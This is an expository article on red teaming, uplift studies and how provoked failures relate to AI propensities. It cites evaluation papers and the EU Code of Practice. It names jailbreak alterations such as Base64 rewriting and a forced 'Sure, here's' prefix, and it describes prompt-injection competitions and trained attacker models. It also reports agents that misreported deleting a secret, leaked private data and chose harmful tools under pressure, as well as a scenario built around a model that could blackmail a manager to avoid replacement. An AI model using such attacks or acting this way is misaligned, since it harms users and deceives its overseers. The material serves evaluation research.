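# Red teaming and uplift studies as tests of what AI systems tend to do

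## What elicitation is and why evaluators rely on it

In AI testing, elicitation means arranging inputs or circumstances to bring out a behaviour, usually a risky one. An evaluator may argue with a chatbot until it gives instructions for making a poison, or place a model in a fictional office where lying would help it finish a task. Developers, outside contractors and government institutes do this before a new model is released. Most of the systems they test are large language models. These programs are trained on enormous quantities of text and respond to a written input (the prompt) with an answer or, increasingly, a series of actions on a computer.

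Evaluators often use elicitation to learn how a system tends to behave, which is different from what it is able to do.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what an AI system can do when it tries. Parking a car is a capability, and whether a driver can reverse into a space depends on how tight it is. A propensity is what a system tends to do in given circumstances. For example, nearly every driver can speed, but whether a particular driver does depends on whether they are late, how empty the road is, and whether there is a camera ahead.

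Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They say a capability shows in how behaviour changes as a task gets harder, and a propensity in how behaviour changes as the incentives change. Extra digits, for example, make arithmetic harder for a language model. They use the word "incentives" broadly. When someone asks a model for help with a harmful act, the incentives include whether the prompt presents the act as justified, whether the user seems malicious or vulnerable, and whether anything suggests that a supervisor is watching.

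What a model can do and what it tends to do can differ in either direction. A commercial chatbot that declines to write a threatening letter could probably write a good one. A small model might try to cheat whenever a task allowed it but lack the skill to succeed. Which property matters more depends on the risk. Someone worried about criminals using a chatbot needs to know what the model can do and how well refusal training, filters and monitoring stop it from giving harmful help. A company that leaves a model to work unattended for hours, with access to its files, needs to know what the model does of its own accord, when nobody has asked it to do harm.

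### Two uses of the word

In capability testing, elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. A model that fails a hard task at first may succeed if the tester gives it more computing time, tools such as a web browser, software that lets it plan and retry (called scaffolding), a better-worded prompt, or further training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI developers by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives examples from published evaluations. Tests of hacking skill used flexible limits on how much text a model could produce. Tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons included "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Evaluators use these methods because they fear that a tester who stops too early will call a dangerous model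 harmless.

In tests of propensity, elicitation means provoking behaviour that the developers do not want. A 2026 document from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports tests of both capability and propensity for its model Mythos 5.1. Anthropic tested how well the model could run an online influence campaign by using a "helpful-only" variant, which lacked the usual training to refuse, so that refusals would not hide its skill. The variant scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still classed the result as inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy to distinguish higher levels of skill and the campaign's targets were simulated people. Anthropic also sent the model malicious requests for coding and computer work to learn what it would agree to. It refused them about as often as other recent Claude models did.

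A model may do badly on a capability test because the tester didn't push it hard enough. In a propensity test, the risk is that the tester pushes too hard, so alarming behaviour may come more from that pressure than from the model's own tendencies.

### Red teaming, constructed scenarios and uplift studies

In red teaming, people or other models search for inputs that make a system fail. The tester usually starts with a request the model should refuse, then alters it until the model complies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two simple alterations: adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", and rewriting the request in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. An alteration that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak. A person or a program then judges whether the reply counts as a failure.

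In a constructed scenario, the evaluator creates a situation in which misconduct could benefit the model, then observes what the model does without asking it to misbehave. For example, a model acting as an office assistant might read in the company's email that a manager plans to replace it, and find embarrassing information in the same mailbox that it could use against the manager. Or the evaluator might set a task that the model can't complete honestly but can easily cheat on.

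Models now do much of this work. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's procedure, an investigator model leads the model under test through simulated situations, and a separate model scores the behaviour on about 30 dimensions. The notes list 2,300 sessions for each model, drawn from roughly 1,150 handwritten descriptions. The investigator can play the user, invent the results of the tested model's actions, and rewind a conversation to try a different line. Because the investigator can rewind, the audit is partly a search for failures and overlaps with red teaming. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour on its audit.

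An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Researchers typically assign volunteers at random to a group that may use the model or a group that has only ordinary resources, such as a search engine. Both groups attempt the same task, which for dangerous subjects is a harmless stand-in or a written plan. The difference between their scores is the uplift. Voudouris and colleagues class both uplift studies and red teaming as forms of elicitation, but uplift results depend so much on the human participants that they may not reflect a model's propensities at all.

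### From war games to system cards

The term "red team" comes from Cold War military exercises in which a red side played the Soviet Union and looked for ways to defeat the other side's plans. Companies and government agencies later adopted the practice for computer security, hiring specialists to break into their networks and explain how they had done it. Both kinds of exercise were meant to find weaknesses before an enemy did, not to estimate how often an enemy would attack.

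Two papers from 2022 applied the method to language models on a large scale. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues had one model write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and used a classifier to find tens of thousands of offensive replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers to talk models of several sizes into harmful replies, and published a collection of 38,961 such attacks. They also compared training methods and found that models trained with human feedback were harder to attack successfully the larger they were, while the other types showed no such trend.

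Red teams have traditionally described what broke and how. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that they increasingly report numbers as well, often an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that a human or automated judge counted as eliciting the unwanted behaviour. Developers and researchers use these rates to rank models, safeguards and attack methods.

The 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's tests and known risks, shows red teaming as part of a developer's routine. OpenAI reports that people inside and outside the company tried to jailbreak the model and that its staff worked on fixes for what these testers found. The company then checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked and ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attackers. Based on this evidence, OpenAI judged Astra significantly more robust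 to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

In a separate safety overview, OpenAI compared the same two models on difficult requests, some from human red teaming and some from real use. Astra did better both at handling the unsafe requests and at not refusing harmless ones. Comparisons like these are good evidence that a model has become harder to break with the attacks in the test. They can't show how often it misbehaves in ordinary use, because the requests were chosen for their difficulty.

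### Why the method appeals

Evaluators rely on elicitation in large part because it is convenient. Voudouris and colleagues, who deny that elicitation measures propensities, grant that it is straightforward to have annotators or automated attackers search for harmful, deceptive or biased behaviour. A developer can do this without a theory of why models misbehave, as long as it has access to the model, some ingenious people and a list of what counts as bad. It can also invite outsiders to take part. One of the system cards that Anthropic published in 2026 has sections on external red teaming and on a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find.

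Evaluators also rely on elicitation because a rare failure may not turn up in weeks of ordinary testing. Nobody is willing to wait for some failures to happen naturally, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen.

Successful elicitation is also easy to verify when the model's failure is flagrant. If a model has given out instructions for a weapon, an expert can read them and confirm that they are real. No comparable check can confirm that a model would never give such instructions. Borderline replies are harder to classify, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that the judges who score replies, human or automated, are often highly imperfect.

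A transcript in which a model threatens an engineer will move a company's board or a minister more than a table of probabilities will, and Voudouris and colleagues count such vivid examples among the reasons why elicitation dominates the study of propensities. Some of this influence is deserved, because the transcript shows that the model can behave this way. But it makes the same impression whether the testers needed two attempts or twenty thousand, and the number of attempts is easily lost when the transcript circulates on its own.

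Red teaming appeals to engineers mainly because they can often fix what it finds. Automated red teaming of OpenAI's models had found "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and OpenAI extended its safeguards for GPT-5.6 to cover more of them. Such a fix is usually worth making whether the fault would have appeared in one conversation in a thousand or one in a hundred million, so engineers can manage without knowing the frequency. But people deciding whether to release a model or let it work unsupervised need to know it.

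### What the European rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, details how providers can meet this and their other duties.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The signatories on the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The chapter's chairs assumed while drafting it that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under its obligations, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security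 Chapter* page. The Commission was to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The safety chapter of the Commission's Code treats propensities as a source of risk in their own right. They "encompass inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns", and the chapter's ten examples include misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, "lawlessness", power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. Signatories must run evaluations "to assess the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances include the tools a model can access and the degree of human oversight. The Code's list of suitable methods includes "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing, human uplift studies", benchmarks, simulations and model organisms (models deliberately trained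 to have a fault so that researchers can study it). The list does not match methods to properties, so a developer is free to offer a red-teaming exercise as its assessment of a propensity.

Propensities carry less weight than capabilities when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers that companies use for this decision "are defined in terms of model capabilities, and may additionally incorporate model propensities".

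The Code also conflates the two uses of "elicitation". Its glossary defines the term as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", in order to accurately measure the full range likely to be attainable. This makes sense for capabilities, because the tester is trying to reach the model's best performance. It is much less clear what enhancing a propensity would accurately measure. If a passenger goads a driver into doing 200 kilometres an hour, this shows how fast he can be pushed to drive, but not how he drives to work.

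An appendix partly separates the two. Signatories must match both the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the conditions in which signatories expect customers to use it. Matching the attackers' skill is the right standard for testing safeguards, while matching the conditions of normal use is more relevant to tendencies. An exercise built to meet one standard will not necessarily meet the other.

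Several provisions of the Commission's Code require more than a successful provocation can show. Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for every systemic risk. Their evaluations must have external validity, which means that the results represent the model's behaviour outside the test. They must give the Commission's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which offers limited protection against reports made up of hand-picked transcripts. They must also describe the limits of their safeguards. As an example of such a limit, the Code notes that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances of that behaviour harder to identify. This is a problem for anyone who values red teaming mainly for the fixes it leads to.

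A company that has to supply a probability often has only its testers' reports that the model failed under a certain kind of pressure, or that it didn't fail after several weeks of pressure. What can anyone conclude about a system's tendencies from either result?

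## The argument that provoked failures do not measure propensities

Voudouris and colleagues accept that a provoked failure is evidence of danger, but they deny that it measures a propensity, however alarming the transcript is. Their argument depends on what kind of property a propensity is.

### Propensities as dispositions

Calling a wine glass fragile means that it would probably break if something struck it hard enough, which can be true even if nothing ever does. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has.

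Voudouris and colleagues hold that capabilities and propensities are dispositions too. On their account, a chatbot has a low propensity to explain how to build a bomb if it would seldom do so even in conversations that gave it strong incentives, whether or not any such conversation has ever taken place.

They take three conditions for dispositions from the philosophical literature. A disposition has a causal basis, meaning that something about the object and something about its surroundings jointly produce the behaviour. A glass, for example, breaks because of both its material and the force of the blow. Dispositions also come in degrees, and people can compare two objects without testing them in identical conditions. The causal condition matters most for AI testing. It rules out a mere statistical pattern, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the mechanism. A tester can find out how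 hard a blow it takes to break a glass without knowing any chemistry. Similarly, a tester could find the circumstances in which a model starts to deceive people without understanding its internal workings.

According to *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, the standard view among philosophers is now that dispositions can't be defined by what would happen under given conditions, largely because of two sorts of counterexample. In "masked" cases, something else blocks the effect. *Teleological Dispositions* discusses the example of a poison, which is disposed to kill but won't kill someone who takes the antidote. In "finkish" cases, the test changes the object. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, considered things that would lose or gain a disposition when they came together.

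AI testing has counterparts to both masked and finkish dispositions. A filter that deletes a model's dangerous answers masks a disposition that the model still has, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test is at least close to a finkish case. Testers can still measure dispositions in both cases, because they can treat the filter as part of the system and signs of a test as part of the circumstances. But they have to decide whether to do so, and their results will depend on that decision.

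### The response function

Voudouris and colleagues write a disposition as a response function:

p(v | π, θ)

Here p is a probability and the vertical bar means "given". The letter v stands for the behaviour, which testers must define well enough to count, such as falsifying a record. π (pi) stands for the features of the circumstances that might affect the behaviour, usually several at once, such as who is asking, what the system stands to gain and whether anyone seems to be watching. θ (theta) stands for whatever it is about the system that makes it respond to those circumstances as it does, which nobody can observe directly. The whole expression is the probability that this system does v in circumstances π.

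To estimate the function, testers keep the system fixed and change the circumstances step by step. They run each setting many times, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, and record how often v occurs. The result is a curve, or a surface if they vary several circumstances, that shows where misbehaviour begins and how steeply its frequency rises. Testers can also compare the results of different systems in matched circumstances.

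Voudouris and colleagues insist that testers define and scale the circumstances before they see how the system behaves. Otherwise the reasoning is circular. If testers label a prompt "high pressure" because the model gave in to it, they learn nothing from finding that the model gives in under high pressure.

The same expression covers capabilities, with π standing for the task's demands instead of the incentives. In a cyberattack, the demands include how many software flaws the attacker must exploit in sequence and how new those flaws are. An incentive might be the user's assurance that the attack is an authorised security test. Voudouris and colleagues call the two kinds of disposition conceptually independent, but a single observation often involves both. A model that doesn't break into a server may have declined to, or may have tried and failed.

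Researchers studying propensities therefore try to make the bad behaviour easy. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which could complete the task, so choosing the harmful tool took no extra skill.

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the method with a test of honesty under pressure. The tester would vary the user's moral justification for a request, the user's apparent need and the signs of monitoring. None of these affects whether the model can write the answer. The tester would estimate the probability of the behaviour in each combination that is ethical to try, then use the pattern to infer what the model would do in the others. They suspect that many propensities won't follow the steadily rising curve typical of capabilities, because a model can be too honest for some tasks as well as too dishonest.

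They present this as a toy illustration, with no data. The behaviour they propose to count is giving "disallowed procedural advice", but a model that accurately explains how to make a poison has broken a rule without lying. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of its own model, defines lapses in honesty as outputs that contradict what the model knows, which is closer to the ordinary meaning. Even a careful paper on measurement can attach the wrong behaviour to the name of a propensity, so choosing v is harder than it looks.

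### Four objections to elicitation

Voudouris and colleagues make the same four objections to elicitation and to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to score capabilities.

Their main objection is that nobody knows what the results measure. They ask readers to imagine measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of how liquids expand with heat. The testers gather some glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark on it, a piece of chocolate and two people willing to dip a hand in the tea. They test each one and note whether the liquid passes the mark, the chocolate melts or the person flinches. Five of the eight indicators react, so the testers report a temperature of 62.5%. This number has some value, because hotter tea would set off more indicators. But it depends on which indicators the testers happened to find, and nobody can use it to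 predict how a new one would react.

Red teaming has a worse sampling problem than benchmarking. A benchmark uses whatever test items are available, whereas a red team keeps looking for prompts until it finds some that provoke the behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues say that elicitation samples "a tiny, adversarially selected region of contextual space". The results can't show whether a behaviour takes elaborate provocation or would turn up almost anywhere.

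If testers record the circumstances of a provoked failure and count their attempts, they have estimated one point on the response function. They don't have the rest of the curve, and often they can't tell where on it their point belongs. They could rank prompts by how urgent they sound, but a request rewritten in Base64 puts no more pressure on a model than the same request in plain English, so it has no obvious place on a scale of pressure.

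Voudouris and colleagues also object that testers often leave unclear whether they measured the bare model, the model with its developer's standing instructions, or a finished product with filters, web search and other tools. In an uplift study, the skill of the human participants affects the result too. Voudouris and colleagues compare a model behind safety filters to a glass in a protective box. The box makes the glass less likely to break, but the glass is just as fragile, and a strong enough shake can still break it. They think testers may reasonably study the model with or without its filters, as long as they specify which.

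Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. Developers increasingly deploy the same models as agents, which act through software tools. In one example, a short prompt tells the model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it will secretly copy itself. A real agent might come across that news in one email among lunch plans, office chat and a fire safety policy, and nobody would ask it the question. To infer the agent's tendencies from the model's answer, a tester has to assume that behaviour carries over from model to agent and from one situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young particularly doubt that it carries over from model to agent, though they call their evidence preliminary.

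This is the easiest of the four objections to meet, and some red teams already have procedures for it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four stages at which outsiders can get access, from early versions without safeguards to the released product. It warns that the early versions don't represent the safety of the version the company intends to release. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* advises testers to state which version they used and to consider testing again on the live product.

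The third objection concerns construct validity, which a test has when it measures what it is supposed to measure. To show that a test has it, testers would need a defensible theory connecting their situations to the propensity, a representative sample of the relevant situations, and controls for irrelevant influences such as the wording of the prompt. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, in which nearly half dealt with contested or undefined concepts and fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support their comparisons. These figures are damaging for benchmarks, but Voudouris and colleagues cite no similar count for red teaming. Their case against red teaming therefore rests on argument here, although attack success rates do have validity problems of their own.

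Their last objection is that provoked results don't extend to cases nobody can test. Evaluators can't let a model design a working virus to find out whether it would. And human experts can't judge whether a model has succeeded once its work is beyond them. Voudouris and colleagues propose borrowing a method from engineers, who estimate the strength of a material without loading it until it fails catastrophically. They would have testers estimate the response function on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones in the relevant ways, then extend it to the dangerous ones. They concede that finding circumstances common to both sets of tasks is the main scientific difficulty.

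### Two models with the same worst case

In a hypothetical example, two models work as office assistants, and evaluators count how often each one falsifies a record under low, medium and high pressure to meet a deadline.

| | Low pressure | Medium pressure | High pressure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary use | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Model A misbehaves | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0.09% |
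| Model B misbehaves | 2% | 20% | 90% | 2.25% |

A red team searching for the worst case would report 90% for both models. Each model's overall rate is the sum of its rates at each pressure level, weighted by that level's share of use. Model A misbehaves only under high pressure, so its overall rate is 0.09%. For Model B, low pressure contributes 1.98%, medium pressure 0.18% and high pressure 0.09%, for a total of 2.25%. So in ordinary use Model B misbehaves 25 times as often as Model A. Most of the difference comes from routine work, which a red team searching for the worst case has little reason to test.

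Now suppose Model B's developer fixes most of what the red team found, and the rate under high pressure falls from 90% to 10%. The next red-team report will show a ninefold improvement, but the overall rate will have fallen only from 2.25% to 2.17%.

But the example also shows a risk in extrapolating from safe conditions. A tester who studied Model A only under low and medium pressure would have seen no failures, and would probably have predicted none under high pressure. Finding the jump to a 90% failure rate requires testing under high pressure, as red teams do.

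Real models can also worsen at different speeds. Sehwag and colleagues increased the pressure in steps, through changes such as tighter deadlines and scarcer resources. The models chose the harmful tool more often as the pressure rose, but the increase was faster in some than in others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 79% of the time under pressure.

### When an attacker chooses the circumstances

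The most important reply to Voudouris and colleagues is that for misuse, the worst case may be what evaluators need to know. Suppose the behaviour in the example were giving instructions for a poison, and pressure were the effort someone puts into a jailbreak. A would-be poisoner looks for a request that works, rather than sending the model a representative sample, and can use it however harmless the other 99.9% of conversations are. Evaluators then need to know the highest value that p(v | π, θ) reaches in any circumstances the attacker can arrange. By that standard Models A and B are equally bad, and the red team was right to report 90% for both.

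Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.4%.

Red teaming suits this purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, a key advantage of red teams over benchmarks is that they can adapt to the system they are testing. The report also warns that the results depend on who is in the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. The worst case a red team finds is a lower limit, because a better team might find something worse.

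Attackers also differ in skill and patience, which a single worst-case figure hides. Someone who never gets beyond medium pressure will get nothing from Model A, but has about a 67% chance of succeeding with Model B within five independent attempts. So even for misuse, the response function gives useful information that the maximum omits. Still, this reply refutes the claim that provoked failures are the wrong thing to look at when the danger comes from an attacker.

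The case for relying on provoked failures is less persuasive for a model that acts on its own. An office assistant meets situations in the course of its work, some often and some hardly ever, and nobody picks the worst possible ones for it. Evaluators who want to know what the assistant will do need to know how it behaves in the common situations.

Rare failures can still matter if a model does enough work. Over 100 million tasks, Model A's overall rate of 0.09% comes to 90,000 falsified records. If a single one could cause a disaster, its developer should fix the model before release, even though Model B is 25 times worse. As long as the developer knew that high-pressure situations sometimes occur, the red team's finding would be enough to justify delaying the release, even though it doesn't measure the model's propensity.

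### Red teams that don't claim to measure

Another reply is that many red teams never set out to measure anything. Microsoft tells testers to make clear in their reports that red teaming exposes risks and does not replace systematic measurement. It warns them not to let readers treat examples of a harm as "a metric for the pervasiveness of that harm". When Microsoft's red team finds a problem, a separate measurement team evaluates how much of a threat it might be.

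OpenAI's stated aims are similar. Ahmad and colleagues list four purposes for external red teaming: discovering new risks, testing safeguards, bringing in specialist knowledge and getting an independent assessment. Estimating how often a model fails isn't one of them. People testing the speech features of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked to. Nobody could have estimated how often this happened until someone had noticed it. OpenAI uses findings like this to develop automated tests, which can then track the behaviour as its models change. In terms of the response function, a red team can discover which behaviours are worth measuring and suggest which circumstances to vary.

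Chouldechova and colleagues also limit their criticism of red teaming, because they consider measurement theory less suited to exercises that aim to produce examples of bad behaviour than to those that report rates.

All this is a good defence of red teaming as a way of finding faults, and Voudouris and colleagues barely contest it. They grant that elicitation reveals possible failures and is useful for narrow engineering purposes. But it doesn't justify using the results as measurements. A developer does that when it offers red teaming as its assessment of a propensity, as the European Commission's Code of Practice allows, whatever its testers intended.

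### Propensity as a rate in expected use

Some people would define a propensity more simply, as how often a system misbehaves in the use it will get. This is the sum of w(π) × p(v | π, θ) over all circumstances π, where w(π) is the share of use that takes place in π. The overall rates in the table are propensities in this sense.

This definition fits the everyday meaning of "tends to", and it gives a company the number it needs to estimate how many records its assistant will falsify next year. Evaluators can also estimate that number without a theory of why models misbehave, by taking a random sample of real use and counting the failures, provided that they can recognise them.

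The drawback is that the rate depends on the customers as well as the model. Suppose both models move to a more stressful workplace, where 50% of the work involves low pressure, 30% medium and 20% high. Model A now misbehaves in 18% of cases and Model B in 25%. The gap has shrunk from a factor of 25 to 1.4, though neither model has changed.

Pressure can even reverse which model misbehaves more often. Take a third invented model, Model C, which misbehaves in 1% of cases at every level of pressure. It misbehaves about 11 times as often as Model A in the original workplace, but Model A misbehaves 18 times as often as Model C in the stressful one.

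Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, find a similar fault in existing tests of propensities. These tests often reduce behaviour to a single score, which is sensitive to the mix of situations in the test.

The two definitions are compatible, because the response function and the mix of circumstances together determine the rate. Different functions can produce the same rate, so the function is more informative when a model is about to be put to a new use. But the definition by expected use shows that a response function isn't the only way to describe what a system tends to do. It doesn't support using provoked failures to measure propensities, because a red team's prompts aren't a sample of expected use.

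### The missing theory

Voudouris and colleagues propose estimating a response function, which requires testers to know which circumstances to vary. They acknowledge that nobody has a mature theory of which circumstances matter for AI systems. But they argue that the people who developed thermometers started from mistaken theories of heat and still made progress, because they stated their assumptions openly and later researchers could correct them.

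In experiments by Sehwag and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases when the tool's name made the harm plain. With a harmless-sounding name, the figure rose to 59.3%, although the tool did the same thing and came with the same warnings about its consequences. A tool's name is not obviously a demand or an incentive, so a tester who varied only the pressure might have missed a factor that nearly quadrupled the rate. Voudouris and colleagues do allow that circumstances may matter in ways that fit neither category.

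Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who include Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the dispositional argument, have tried to build a working alternative. They treat a propensity as a system's position, θ, on a scale. For risk aversion, the scale runs from reckless to too cautious to act. Each task has a band of positions that lead to success, and the probability of success is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

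where l and u are the lower and upper ends of the band, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how steep the edges are, and A adjusts the peak to 1. The first σ term is small for a system that is too reckless for the task, and the second is small for one that is too cautious. If u is infinite, there is no such thing as too much, and the formula becomes a standard model of capability. A language model sets the band for each task from written guidelines, without looking at which systems failed. This meets the demand that testers define the circumstances independently of the behaviour.

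They tested the method on four traits: preferring red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. When they instructed models to lean one way or the other, the measured position usually moved as instructed. They then checked whether the method helped to predict which questions models would answer correctly, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities to 18 measures of a task's demands raised the score by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor. When the benchmark was familiar, the gain was only 0.0015, too small to distinguish from chance. These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but traits such as a preference for red are very different from a willingness to deceive.

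*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach to 28 traits, including the need for power and Machiavellianism. One language model wrote 8,376 multiple-choice questions, each with an intended band, and another judged the band for each question without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%. Romero and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth about which band is right. They didn't estimate any system's propensity in this exercise, and they leave agents to future research.

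So evaluators can't yet replace elicitation with well-founded response functions for dangerous behaviour, and Voudouris and colleagues call their proposal a scaffold rather than a finished method. Even so, a worst case still doesn't measure a propensity. Testing at just three levels of pressure was enough to tell Model A from Model B, so in the meantime a developer can choose a few circumstances that seem likely to matter, test the model at several levels of each and publish all the rates.

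## Adversarial red teaming and attack success rates

### How an exercise runs

A red team starts with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is and what they can do. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports an automated exercise against three of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It assumes that the attacker is an outsider targeting a released product, who can send text to a model and read its replies but can't see its internal workings.

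The team also needs goals, meaning harmful requests that the model ought to refuse. Franco used 7,826 of them in ten categories, including privacy, cybersecurity and child safety. The attacker was a separate, uncensored language model that wouldn't refuse to take part. In some attacks it rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, and in others it read the target's reply, revised its prompt and tried again. Franco also tried fixed disguises, which change the wording of a request in the same way whatever the target replies.

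Someone then has to decide which attacks worked. In Franco's exercise, a fast automated scorer rated replies during the attack to guide the search. Franco then had five models from five companies review every apparent success, and counted it only if at least four classified the reply as harmful. The attack success rate was the number of confirmed successes divided by the number of attempts. For the two kinds of attack that Franco tried on all three models, the rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The fixed disguises, which Franco didn't try on Fable 5.1, worked less than 0.2% of the time.

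Humans can also carry out the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with cash prizes, in which contestants planted instructions in material that an agent would read while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in the final message to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model scored the message. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

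The contestants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the agent's conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to make it take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, "rather than real-world attack frequencies". Even "upper bound" is too strong, because better contestants might have succeeded more often. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

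### Red teaming without a rate

Some red teams do not report an attack success rate. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes an exercise in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a handful of agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each agent could run commands on its own machine and use email and a chat server. The exercise produced eleven case studies.

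In one of them, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner told it a secret and then asked it to delete the email that mentioned it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. The researcher kept pressing, and twice approved a drastic alternative the agent had proposed. The agent then wiped its own email setup and announced that the secret was gone. Its owner found the email still in the online mailbox. In another case, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but when someone asked for the whole email, the agent provided it with the number included.

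These cases are useful because they show how the failures happened. The first agent's report didn't match the state of its mailbox, so developers can check such reports against the system itself. The second agent protected the number only when someone asked for it by name, so developers can test indirect requests too.

Shapira and colleagues state that their goal was "not to statistically estimate failure rates". They reason that one concrete counterexample is enough to establish a vulnerability, but showing that a system is robust takes extensive evidence.

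A success rate couldn't be calculated from the researchers' records anyway, because they didn't document every failed attempt and they changed their methods as they went. In one case, an agent refused to follow planted instructions about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the instructions, sometimes using what the agent said when it refused, and the agent eventually complied every time. The success rate could be about 50% or 100%, depending on whether the reworded attempts count. Several researchers also failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded.

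The study also describes attacks that the agents resisted, including more than 14 variations on a single approach. Shapira and colleagues point out that their setup went against the security advice for the software they used, which is not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. An owner who followed that advice would have prevented at least some of the agents' failures.

### Training a model to search

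Human testers are slow and expensive, so researchers also train models to find prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call these investigator models in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*.

Their method relies on it being much easier to get a response from a prompt than to find a prompt for a given response. They first sent the target model a large number of prompts and recorded its responses. Then they used these pairs to train the investigator to suggest a prompt when given a response.

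In the next stage, the investigator generated several prompts for each response the researchers wanted. They measured how likely each prompt made that response and trained the investigator to prefer the more effective ones. The investigator tended to settle on a single strategy, so in later rounds they penalised prompts that earlier rounds would have produced.

The investigator had 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. An automated grader recorded a success on all 50 against Llama 3.1 8B, the small Meta model the investigator had trained on. Its prompts succeeded on at most 28% of the requests against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Li and colleagues note that the grader sometimes counts harmless replies as successes.

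A success rate therefore depends on the searcher as well as the target. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a harmless fault, in which a model withdraws a correct answer because the user wrongly objects to it. A published set of 73 test conversations never produced this fault in Llama 3.1 8B, but a searcher model trained by trial and error against Llama produced it in 51.6% of attempts. Published tests did better at making Llama forget a user's stated preferences, succeeding 40% of the time compared with the trained searcher's 22%.

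There is also a mathematical reason why a good investigator doesn't reveal a propensity. Li and colleagues describe their training as approximating p(x | y), the probability of each prompt x given the response y. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | y) = p(y | x) × p(x) / p(y)

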